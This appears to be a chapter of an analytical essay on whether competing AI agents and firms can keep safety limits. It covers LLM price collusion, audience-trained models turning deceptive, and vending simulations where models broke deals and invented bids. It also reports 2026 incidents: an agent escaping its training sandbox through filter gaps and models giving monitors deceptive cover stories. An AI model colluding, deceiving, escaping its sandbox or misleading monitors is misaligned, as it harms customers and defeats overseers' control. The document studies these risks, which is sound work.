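A group can also have abilities that none of its members has, and it is easy to confuse this with having a goal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people routinely do, and most safety researchers expect it to arrive as one system from one developer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*, which is that AGI may instead first appear in a network of agents that pass work to one another, none of which is general on its own.

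Their example is a financial report. One agent divides the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse trends, and the first combines the results. The network can produce the report although no agent in it could do so alone. They expect economics to favour such networks, because a leading model is too expensive for most tasks and cheap specialists are good enough. How fast the networks grow would depend on how easily firms can connect agents and substitute them for staff.

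The transition could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better way to assign tasks. It might not need a central coordinator, since agents could buy skills from one another. People might take part too, doing narrow jobs that the software can't. Tomašev and colleagues warn that, for these reasons, nobody may notice the transition at first.

The economic part of the hypothesis looks less certain than it did in 2025, because developers have since built single models that can do many of these jobs. But firms may still use cheap specialized models for routine work, and they can connect general models into a network as easily as narrow ones. The warning also still applies, because testing the agents separately would not reveal what they can do together.

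It is less clear that such a network would have goals. Tomašev and colleagues cite List and Pettit for the claim that group agents may have "motivational states distinct from those of their constituents", but they also describe agents that interact like traders in a financial market, where prices coordinate their actions. Of these two kinds of collective, only a group agent needs to have goals. A market can combine the knowledge of thousands of traders without having a goal of its own. Similarly, the world's scientists can achieve together what none could alone, even if they don't agree on what their discoveries are for.

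The proposed signs of patchwork AGI concern ability. Observers would look for networks that routinely solve tasks no member could solve alone, across enough different fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A network could show all of these signs and still stop working whenever its customers stopped paying. A test for a goal would be closer to Flint's definition of an optimizing system. Observers would block the network's usual route to some result, or change what its customers ask for, and see whether the network still reached the same result.

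A highly capable network without a goal can still be dangerous, because somebody may give it one, for example by putting an orchestrator with an open-ended goal in charge. Without an orchestrator like this, such a goal could emerge only if the agents' separate rewards happened to combine to produce it, as the two couriers' did, or if the agents made deals with one another.

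## What happens when bounded AI agents compete

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a network of bounded agents with no orchestrator. The agents bid for the right to act, pay one another and go bankrupt, which makes the network the closest laboratory model so far of competition between bounded agents.

### A market in which agents go bankrupt

All the agents run on the same language model, which never changes. They differ in their written instructions, which cover when to wake up and what to do. Each agent has a fixed bid and an account. At every step of a task, the agents whose wake-up condition is met enter an auction. The highest bidder takes one action, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward its action earns. The agent that acts first pays its bid to the house.

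Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 4, and a correct answer earns 10. Each agent pays its bid and receives the next agent's bid, except that the verifier, which comes last, receives the 10. The planner and executor gain 1 each, and the verifier gains 6. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 4 and the other two still gain 1 each. But a verifier that keeps losing 4 goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the executor for its work. Losses therefore reach the earlier agents without anyone judging the separate steps.

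Between tasks every agent pays rent, and agents whose accounts fall below zero disappear. Rich agents create new agents with slightly altered versions of their own instructions, and bankrupt agents leave behind amended versions that try to correct their failures. Qi and colleagues call the first process exploitation and the second exploration. A newcomer bids slightly more than its highest competitor the first time it wakes up, so it acts at least once before the market can eliminate it.

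In the mathematics test, each agent could write only about 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) at a time. The starting population solved 15.9 percent of the problems. After training, the best run solved 57.0 percent and the average run 43.9 percent. A single agent with the same model and no such limits solved 51.9 percent, less than the best run but more than the average.

Another test used questions about companies' financial filings. Answering them took four tools, and each agent had only one. Qi and colleagues removed parts of the market in turn to see which ones mattered.

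| Version | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| One agent with all four tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Without exploration, average accuracy fell by half, which fits the theory that selecting from a fixed list can't do better than the best item on it. Removing the auction lowered accuracy much less, so renewing the population seems to have mattered more than the bidding.

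Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with all four tools to the market of specialists. The generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to a single agent, while two lines of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues found that the generalist's instructions had become long and vague because they had to cover every job, while the specialists' had become more exact. This is some evidence against Hendrycks's expectation that competition will widen agents' tasks. But this is only one test, and the specialists had no managers who could save money by giving them more tools.

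The market pushes consistently toward whatever earns the reward. But Qi and colleagues chose the reward, and no agent could change it. Accuracy also can't exceed 100 percent. The system did not resist correction either. For the final tests, the researchers switched selection off by freezing the population and its bids and stopping all payments, rent and births. Nobody can switch off selection in the couriers' market. The couriers' rewards also come from customers, who may pay for something other than what they would want if they knew more.

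### What an audience rewards

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou studied what happens when the reward is an audience's approval. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In one variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

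They had each trained model compete against its untrained version before the simulated audience, and used another model to flag harmful content. The table shows the results for the variant that learned from the audience's thoughts.

| Job and model | Contests won after training | Content flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
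| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary makes the effect look larger because it reports relative changes. For example, it lists a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. That rise is from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, and the sales and deception figures come from different training methods.

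The direction is still worrying, because the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure that they plotted. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell even as its posts became more popular, so a message can evidently become more popular without becoming less accurate.

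Writing one sales pitch is a bounded task. The couriers' advertising agent could keep to all its limits while its advertisements became less honest with each campaign, because none of those limits concern honesty.

The experiment is further from real competition than the paper's title suggests. Both messages in each training pair came from the same model, so a monopolist could train its advertising the same way, though rivals give a firm a stronger reason to do so. The simulated buyers also never received the product, so they could not return it, warn their friends or complain to a regulator. El and Zou's results show what selection by first impressions favours, but a courier that delivers hours later than promised will soon lose customers.

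### Agents that learn from the last round

A model's behaviour can drift without retraining. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), eight agents play three rounds of a game in which each decides whether to collude. In one version, collusion succeeds if at least four agents take part. Each colluder's capital grows by 20 percent if collusion succeeds and shrinks by 20 percent if it fails, while the other agents' capital stays the same. Colluding therefore increases an agent's capital on average if success is more likely than not.

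Han and colleagues had trained some of the models to avoid collusion, and at first this helped. When collusion needed at least four agents to succeed, 76.8 percent of the untrained agents initially colluded, compared with 57.1 percent after one kind of training and 35.7 percent after another. But every agent then saw what the others had done and earned. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged imitation and collusion spread. In one game among trained agents, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to almost nothing.

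So collusion can spread or die out among the same agents, depending on how easily it succeeds and what happens in the first round. This is a weaker kind of direction than the steady selection pressure in *Economy of Minds*, and collusion cannot spread further once all eight agents take part.

The experiment matters for bounded agents because the models themselves stayed the same between rounds, and only the record of past results in their instructions changed. The couriers' pricing agent shuts down after drawing up each week's list, but if next week's agent reads how the last list performed, the series of agents can learn things that no single agent runs long enough to learn. Deleting the record should undo the drift, although the company would also lose any useful experience in it.

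This kind of drift can happen without other agents. In a second experiment, a model could solve a problem with a coding tool at a cost of 0.7 or without it at a cost of 0.2. One trained model used the tool on 57.3 percent of hard problems at first. After it had seen five easy problems, which rarely need the tool, it used the tool on 17.2 percent of hard problems, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. Similarly, a courier's agent that learned from a month of light traffic might skip expensive checks.

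### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Learning from the record can also weaken competition itself. In the earlier example of firms that hold or undercut their prices, the holders died out because every firm had a fixed policy and met its rivals at random. Suppose instead that the same two firms meet every season. Each holds its price until the other undercuts, and from then on undercuts forever. A firm that always holds earns 3 a season. One that undercuts earns 5 once and 1 in every later season. If a firm values each season at δ times the one before it, holding is at least as good when

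3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. Two reasonably patient firms can therefore keep prices high without ever speaking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion. The calculation shows that they can do this, but it does not predict that they will.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would collude. Two GPT-4 agents sold similar products for 300 periods. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profit, but did not know how demand worked or that its rival was a machine. They could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

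Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One set repeated that profit was important, and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. The first led to clearly higher prices than the second, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose, and to profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either version without expecting the wording to affect prices.

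To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the notes the agents wrote for themselves. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and resumed the simulations. Prices rose substantially, so the notes were a cause of the high prices.

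A separate run of the model set each price, and its only memory was the market's history and the previous run's notes. The agents were therefore as short-lived as the couriers' pricing agent. Their focus on long-run profit came from those notes and from the open-ended instruction to maximize it. An agent told to "draw up a list that covers our costs plus five percent" would have had much less use for a long-run strategy.

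In a 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report similar results with the much more capable GPT-5.2. They also note that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI. This adoption makes the question practical, but it is not evidence that these airlines' prices are collusive.

### What breaks the high prices

Real competitors differ from each other more than two copies of GPT-4 do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with an open model, DeepSeek-R1, and varied the agents. They made an agent patient or impatient by changing how far ahead they instructed it to look.

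| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger model and a smaller one, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Patience mattered because, as in the calculation, an impatient seller gains more from undercutting now, which gives the patient one less reason to hold its price. A seller with less data cannot reliably tell when its rival has undercut it, so it cannot punish the rival. A patient agent also failed to keep prices high for long against an older type of pricing algorithm that learns by trial and error. Differences in model size didn't help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

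This is bad news for the couriers' customers, since three patient agents produced the highest prices, while five barely raised them. Collusion between language models therefore seems to depend on the number of firms much as collusion between people does. A city could do more to lower delivery prices by attracting two more couriers than by inspecting the software of the existing three.

How a company uses its model also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies markets where sellers offer identical products and all customers buy from the cheapest. High prices should be hardest to sustain in these markets, because a tiny price cut wins every customer. Most older pricing algorithms do end up setting prices near cost, although those that learn only from their own profits can take 100,000 to 10 million periods to get there.

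Language models that saw the full history of both prices and set a new price every period kept prices high even in this market. In another arrangement, the model was used less often. It received a summary of past results every 25 periods and returned a set of probabilities, from which a simple program drew the prices. When both sellers used this arrangement, prices fell toward the competitive level. When the sellers used different arrangements, one model sometimes held a high price while the other stayed just below it, and both earned more than they would have under competition. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator cannot judge a pricing agent from its instructions and its model alone.

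In the cheaper arrangement, the model acts less often and receives less information. These limits made the market more competitive, as with the traders that bid at random. Restricting the couriers' pricing agents for safety may therefore increase the pressure on the firms that use them.

### Agreements, betrayals and price wars

Agents that can talk to each other collude openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has models try to make as much money as possible running simulated vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes one such test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven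 AI Risks* adds that Claude Opus 5 broke agreements with rivals, invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In one case it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. This is close to the instrumental goals people fear in a single maximizer, but the agent had an open-ended goal and a year to pursue it. The simulations are therefore better evidence about firms that drop their agents' limits than about firms that keep them.

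Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it joined price cartels less often than its predecessors. A company that chose its model by final bank balance would have passed it over, which is how Hendrycks expects selection to work. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on another Andon Labs test, Blueprint-Bench 2, so its better conduct may not be why it earned less.

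Competition between language models can also fail in the opposite direction. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), sellers undercut one another until they charged less than their goods cost. An agent that offers the lowest price may be doing what its user wants while helping to ruin the market. The researchers trained agents on whole market episodes, scoring them by their effect on everyone, and the agents learned to avoid such price spirals.

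Language models in a market can therefore settle near the monopoly price, near cost or below cost, depending on their number, their instructions and the information they have. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always drives prices in one direction. The first two outcomes have a stopping point, and sellers can keep prices below cost only until their money runs out.

High prices would also weaken the pressure that Critch describes. In the earlier example of a €4.00 delivery sold for €4.20, waiting for a manager cost four cents, or 20 percent of the profit. If €4.20 is the competitive price and collusion adds 22 percent, the courier charges about €5.12, and the same wait costs less than 4 percent of its profit. The firm can afford to keep its agents' limits because its customers pay for them. It would still gain four cents by dropping the limits, but it would no longer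 need to do so to survive.

### Private gains and shared losses

Agents can also compete for a resource that isn't rationed by price. For example, seven electric vans may share two charging points with nobody assigning places. Johnson (2026) modelled such a case in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, using seven agents that ran very small language models. In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. The agents that try win if their number is within the capacity; otherwise the system overloads and those that held back win. The agents don't know the capacity, and each forecasts demand from recent rounds. In the more sophisticated versions, they also differ from one another, adapt to their results and form groups.

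When the resource could serve more than about half the agents, the sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it. With less capacity, they did worse than the simplest population, in which each agent decides at random. When the resource could serve only one agent, the population with groups overloaded it 91.5 percent of the time. Some agents in that population still won 84.2 percent of their rounds, presumably because they held back while others tried to use the resource.

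The comparison flatters the simple population. Its agents try with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so whoever built them already knew both numbers. With seven agents and one place, each tries with probability 1/7, and the chance that two or more try at once is

1 − (6/7)⁷ − 7 × (1/7) × (6/7)⁶ ≈ 26%

A city that knew enough to set these odds could instead give each van a time slot and avoid overloads entirely. Johnson shows that agents that learn separately can do much worse than a simple rule set by someone who can see the whole system.

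"Intelligence" in his title also means variety and adaptation more than reasoning. His models are years old and only predicted the next number in a list. But he cites a study in which far larger commercial models did worse at the same game than smaller ones. *The Energy Society* (2026) found a less uniform effect when it made agents compete for scarce work. Cutting the jobs from 12 to 6 a round left the larger models active for fewer rounds. Three small models stayed active throughout, and two of them became more efficient when agents could cooperate. This may be because agents spent less effort choosing from a shorter list of jobs.

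The overloads don't seem to come from a system that resists correction. They persist because no agent can see or change the capacity, and a third charging point or a timetable would help immediately. Shared losses are harder to correct when the agents that cause them profit. *CEO Arena* (2026) put language models in charge of eight companies in one market for 500 simulated days. The models set prices, bought supplies and spent money on marketing, research and service. The researchers replaced one chief executive at a time in otherwise matched runs to measure its effect on rivals as well as on its own company. In some cases, a company's gains came with losses for the whole market.

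Most of the models also lost money on average, so the AI executives in this simulation were not yet the relentless optimizers in Critch's stories, and a board would probably have replaced them.

### When a company divides a task among agents

In a competing firm, bounded agents spend most of their time cooperating with one another. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, 2026) compares such teams with single agents on twelve tasks in which business goals conflict with ethical ones. Ten were consulting projects, such as helping a bank increase profits from its loans, that resembled cases in which American regulators had punished companies. The other two were software projects. One was a news recommender that would get more views by promoting false stories. The other was a hospital system that decided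 which patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and could save money by treating fewer.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. With the newer Opus 4.5, most of the gap disappeared in two of the three settings. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, with each scored from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
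|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Part of the gap in consulting arose because single agents refused the work more often, and refusals were given a perfect ethics score. But about 78 percent of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, with an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

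Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the problem. A single agent that could see the whole project always considered its ethics. In a team, agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without mentioning any. Limits that weren't written into a sub-task tended to be lost when the manager agent divided the work. This complicates proposals like Hyland and colleagues', which aim to make systems safer by giving each agent less to do and see. Their design would still stop a secret from leaking across a boundary, but might also leave no agent able to see that the project as a whole is wrong.

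Corrections from inside the team also often failed, though nobody had designed the team to resist them. When an agent in the consultancy raised an ethical concern, agents with narrow tasks ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. The project went on without the objector, much as Critch's group keeps walking to the restaurant when one member drops out. Reviewers were little help. In one run of the news project, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximize false stories, even though it had built a more balanced algorithm itself.

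A person outside the team could still have changed its instructions or rejected its proposal. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap with two of OpenAI's models. One scored poorly on ethics with or without a team, and the other followed instructions too badly for its teams to function. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings, which suggests that better training can carry over to teams, but the news recommender shows that it doesn't always.

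These teams had no rivals, so the experiment cannot show what competition would add. A courier whose teams earn more by overlooking a rule has a reason not to look into why. A courier that wants its vans to keep to the speed limit has to make sure the instruction reaches the routing agent, not just the orchestrator, because the routing agent otherwise receives only the addresses and the time.

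## Whether people in charge can hold a limit against rivals

If AI agents do only bounded tasks, only the people who assign the tasks can set a limit. A courier manager who thinks €4.00 a parcel is cheap enough can choose not to ask for €3.90. But that works only if people still make such decisions once AI can make them faster, and if the company can survive stopping there.

### Fast tactics and slow strategy

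Drexler expects people to keep making the important decisions. In Section 27 of his report, he separates tactics from strategy. In tactical settings such as missile defence and high-frequency trading, a fraction of a second can decide who wins, so competitors will let AI act directly, and those who refuse may lose. A strategy guides actions over a long time, mistakes in it do more harm, and people may disagree about what would count as success, so quality matters more than speed. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can take the time to choose among them.

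A strategy that people make slowly can still allow fast action. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades but which provides for an immediate counterstrike. A courier manager could let the pricing agent match any rival's price within a minute but never go below €4.10, and review that floor every quarter. The agent would act as quickly as any rival's, and the manager would still set the floor. Drexler calls the arguments that competition would force people to give up strategic control "surprisingly weak".

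His argument about who will decide is more persuasive than his argument about what they will decide. A manager with full authority over the floor may still lower it every quarter because the other couriers have lowered theirs. The officials in Critch's story about automatic retaliation also made the final decision, but that didn't help them. People can stop the process only if stopping is one of their options and someone can bear the consequences.

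Drexler would have AI advisers filter plans by Pareto criteria, discarding a plan only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A plan that keeps costs at €4.00 and gives drivers longer breaks would stay on the list beside a cheaper plan without the longer breaks. But he accepts that competition may favour AI systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". A firm that rents out AI advisers has a reason to offer advice that managers like to hear.

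Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps because more powerful people no longer trust them. This is an ordinary risk in most companies. Shareholders who see a rival's profits rising can replace a manager who insists on keeping a limit, so competition can remove the limit without any AI system taking over the manager's job.

### What a person costs as the machine gets faster

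In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues against a stricter proposal, under which AI would only give advice and people would approve and carry out every action. Gwern expects AI that acts on its own to displace these "tool AIs". Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can therefore at most double its speed.

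Human approval slows a company by a larger proportion as its AI improves. Suppose a pricing agent takes 60 minutes to draw up a list and a manager takes 10 minutes to approve it. Removing the manager would cut the total from 70 minutes to 60, or by 14 percent. If a better model draws up the list in one minute, the same 10-minute approval makes the process take 11 minutes instead of one, eleven times as long.

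This matters more when people respond to the result quickly. The vans leave once a day, so spending ten minutes checking the routes the evening before makes almost no difference. But customers who compare prices on their phones might leave during a ten-minute price check.

The evidence from Gwern that is most awkward for Drexler concerns "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the programs but still contributed a great deal by choosing among the suggested moves. Drexler gives human strategists much the same job. From around 2007, however, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game.

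Chess players all agree on what counts as winning, so a program that plays better also chooses better. A company that has to weigh its drivers' rest against cheaper delivery has no agreed score, and its owners may have knowledge that the software lacks. The preparation that chess still leaves to people is also slow, and closer to strategy than to tactics. The comparison therefore supports Gwern's argument only where everyone accepts a single measure of success, as many companies unfortunately do with profit.

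A company can also lose control of a machine while keeping a person to oversee it. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, while operational pressure slowly turned them into rubber stamps. People who rarely overrule a machine also lose the skill to do it well, as drivers who always follow GPS directions do. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the move to autonomous agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

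### The check-in game

In Critch's example, a company's board has an automated chief executive that always obeys it. At first, regular meetings keep the executive close to what the directors want. Then the board notices that the meetings slow the company down and tells the executive to hold fewer of them. The executive may warn that its decisions will suit the directors less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Boards everywhere do the same, though each wishes the others would stop.

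A simple game can represent both this story and Drexler's reply. Suppose two courier companies each earn €100,000 a year while both boards keep their check-ins. If only one company drops them, it moves faster and takes €30,000 of its rival's business. But any company without check-ins loses €20,000 a year to mistakes that its board would have caught. The table shows annual profits in thousands of euros, with the first company's profit first.

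| | Second keeps check-ins | Second drops them |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps check-ins | 100, 100 | 70, 110 |
| First drops them | 110, 70 | 80, 80 |

As with the two couriers that both advertised, each company earns 10 more by dropping its check-ins, whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn 80 instead of 100. Neither gains business from the other, and both now pay for the mistakes.

More generally, let g be the profit a company gains from the business it wins by dropping its check-ins while its rival keeps them, and let r be the cost of the extra mistakes. Dropping them changes the company's profit by g − r whatever the rival does, so both boards drop them if g is greater than r and keep them if r is greater. Drexler in effect argues that for strategic decisions g is small and r is large, because speed matters little and errors are expensive. Gwern argues that g grows as AI gets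 faster. Both may be right, about different decisions or about the same decision in different years.

*Liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, might protect the check-ins. Suppose that, in the game, each company's unchecked mistakes also do €15,000 of damage a year to other people, for example when vans hit cyclists. If the company has to pay for this, r rises from 20 to 35, which is more than 30. Each board then does better to keep its check-ins whatever the other does, so neither has to trust or watch its rival. But liability deters less when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns, because a courier company worth €2 million can lose no more from a €1 billion disaster than from a €2 million one.

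The penalty in an enforceable agreement can be small and doesn't have to match the harm from a breach. A company gains only €10,000 a year by dropping check-ins, so a fine slightly above that is enough if inspectors catch every breach. If they catch one in four, the fine has to exceed €40,000. But the agreement must cover every serious competitor, since a single outsider without check-ins could take business from the companies that kept theirs.

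Repeated play can protect the check-ins without a regulator, by the same logic that let two sellers keep their prices high. Each board keeps its check-ins until it discovers that the other has dropped them, then drops its own for good. Prices are public and board meetings are not, so suppose that discovery takes n years. A cheating company earns 110 in each of those years and 80 afterwards. If it values each year's profit at δ times the previous year's, keeping its check-ins pays at least as well when

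100 ≥ 110(1 − δⁿ) + 80δⁿ

which simplifies to δⁿ ≥ ⅓. With δ = 0.7, the arrangement holds if the rival would discover the breach within three years but fails if it would take four.

The threat of retaliation works only if there is a later round in which to carry it out. Suppose a year's lead is enough to drive the rival out of business. The company that drops its check-ins then earns 110 in the first year and 180 in every later one, when it has all the customers but still pays for its mistakes. A patient company now has even more reason to drop its check-ins. Critch's worry about the early years of advanced AI concerns this version of the game.

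Market power also helps. If customers are slow to switch and only €15,000 of business would move, g falls below r and the firm keeps its check-ins. A monopolist has no rival to take business from, so its g is zero. Slack has a similar effect in ordinary firms, where managers under little pressure may keep a check out of habit. But customers pay for this safety, as they do with the colluding pricing agents. A monopolist's check-ins also protect only what its board cares about.

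The outcome also changes if falling behind hurts a company more than getting ahead helps it. Suppose the slower company still loses €30,000 but the faster one gains only €15,000, because the other customers take their parcels to the post office. A company that drops its check-ins alone now earns €95,000, less than the €100,000 it would earn by keeping them. But if its rival has already dropped them, it earns €80,000 by following and only €70,000 by keeping its own. Each board will keep its check-ins as long as it trusts the other to do so, so reliable information about what the other is doing could replace fines. It's hard to tell from outside which game two companies are playing. In both, each company benefits when its rival slows down, so each has a reason to call publicly for everyone to slow down.

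### Pauses by AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models have made many such calls. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believe that they can't safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a September 2026 essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

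These companies have already handed a good deal of their own work to AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that work also took 26 percent of the time, and Claude could do it instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 35 percent. People would still set most of the pace, so a company that wants to go much faster has to hand over more.

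Much less of the strategy has moved to agents. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems (Fortune, 2026). High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work that its researchers handed to agents. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. This is roughly the division of labor that Drexler predicted. But people may be keeping the planning because AI isn't yet good enough at it, in which case the division could disappear as AI improves.

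OpenAI has also shown that a company can stop on its own, at least briefly. After unreleased AI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

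On September 20, an agent in an isolated OpenAI training environment found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That same month it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

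Each training pause lasted about two weeks or less. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no amount. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In the earlier reinvestment model, a company that gave up 20 percent of its growth rate would end up at 63 percent of the size of a rival that grew tenfold. OpenAI would probably lose less than that, because monitoring covers only part of its computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that the overhead will squeeze developers' margins, although OpenAI has said it won't pass the cost directly to customers.

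OpenAI gave up less in these pauses than it would under a lasting limit. ChatGPT stayed available during the September pause, so OpenAI mainly lost research time rather than sales. It was also turning customers away. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. This made g small for the moment, and the incidents had just made r look large. OpenAI was not entirely alone either, since Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. Neither of OpenAI's pauses shows what it would do if a rival overtook it.

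OpenAI's new monitoring procedure is more encouraging, because it keeps people in charge without making them approve every step. Automated detectors monitor the models and page a team when something looks wrong. If the team can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, it is expected to pause the activity. Gwern's point about delay has little force here, since people slow the work only when there is an alarm. Drexler likewise argued that people can guide and monitor AI development from outside its main loop. But the procedure depends on the detectors detecting the problem. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a deceptive "cover story".

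Anthropic and OpenAI may face a longer test of whether their leaders can hold a limit against rivals. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies and found that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Some also fear executives will choose profit over safety. Anthropic replied that it may hold back "even when it costs us" and said it had delayed pre-training, the first stage of building a model, to improve security.

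Some employees are discussing whether to use future models only internally. Rivals can see whether a company has released a model, but not what the company does with it in private. If developers agreed to limit only releases, they could keep racing by using better models in their own research. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

### Turning restraint into an agreement

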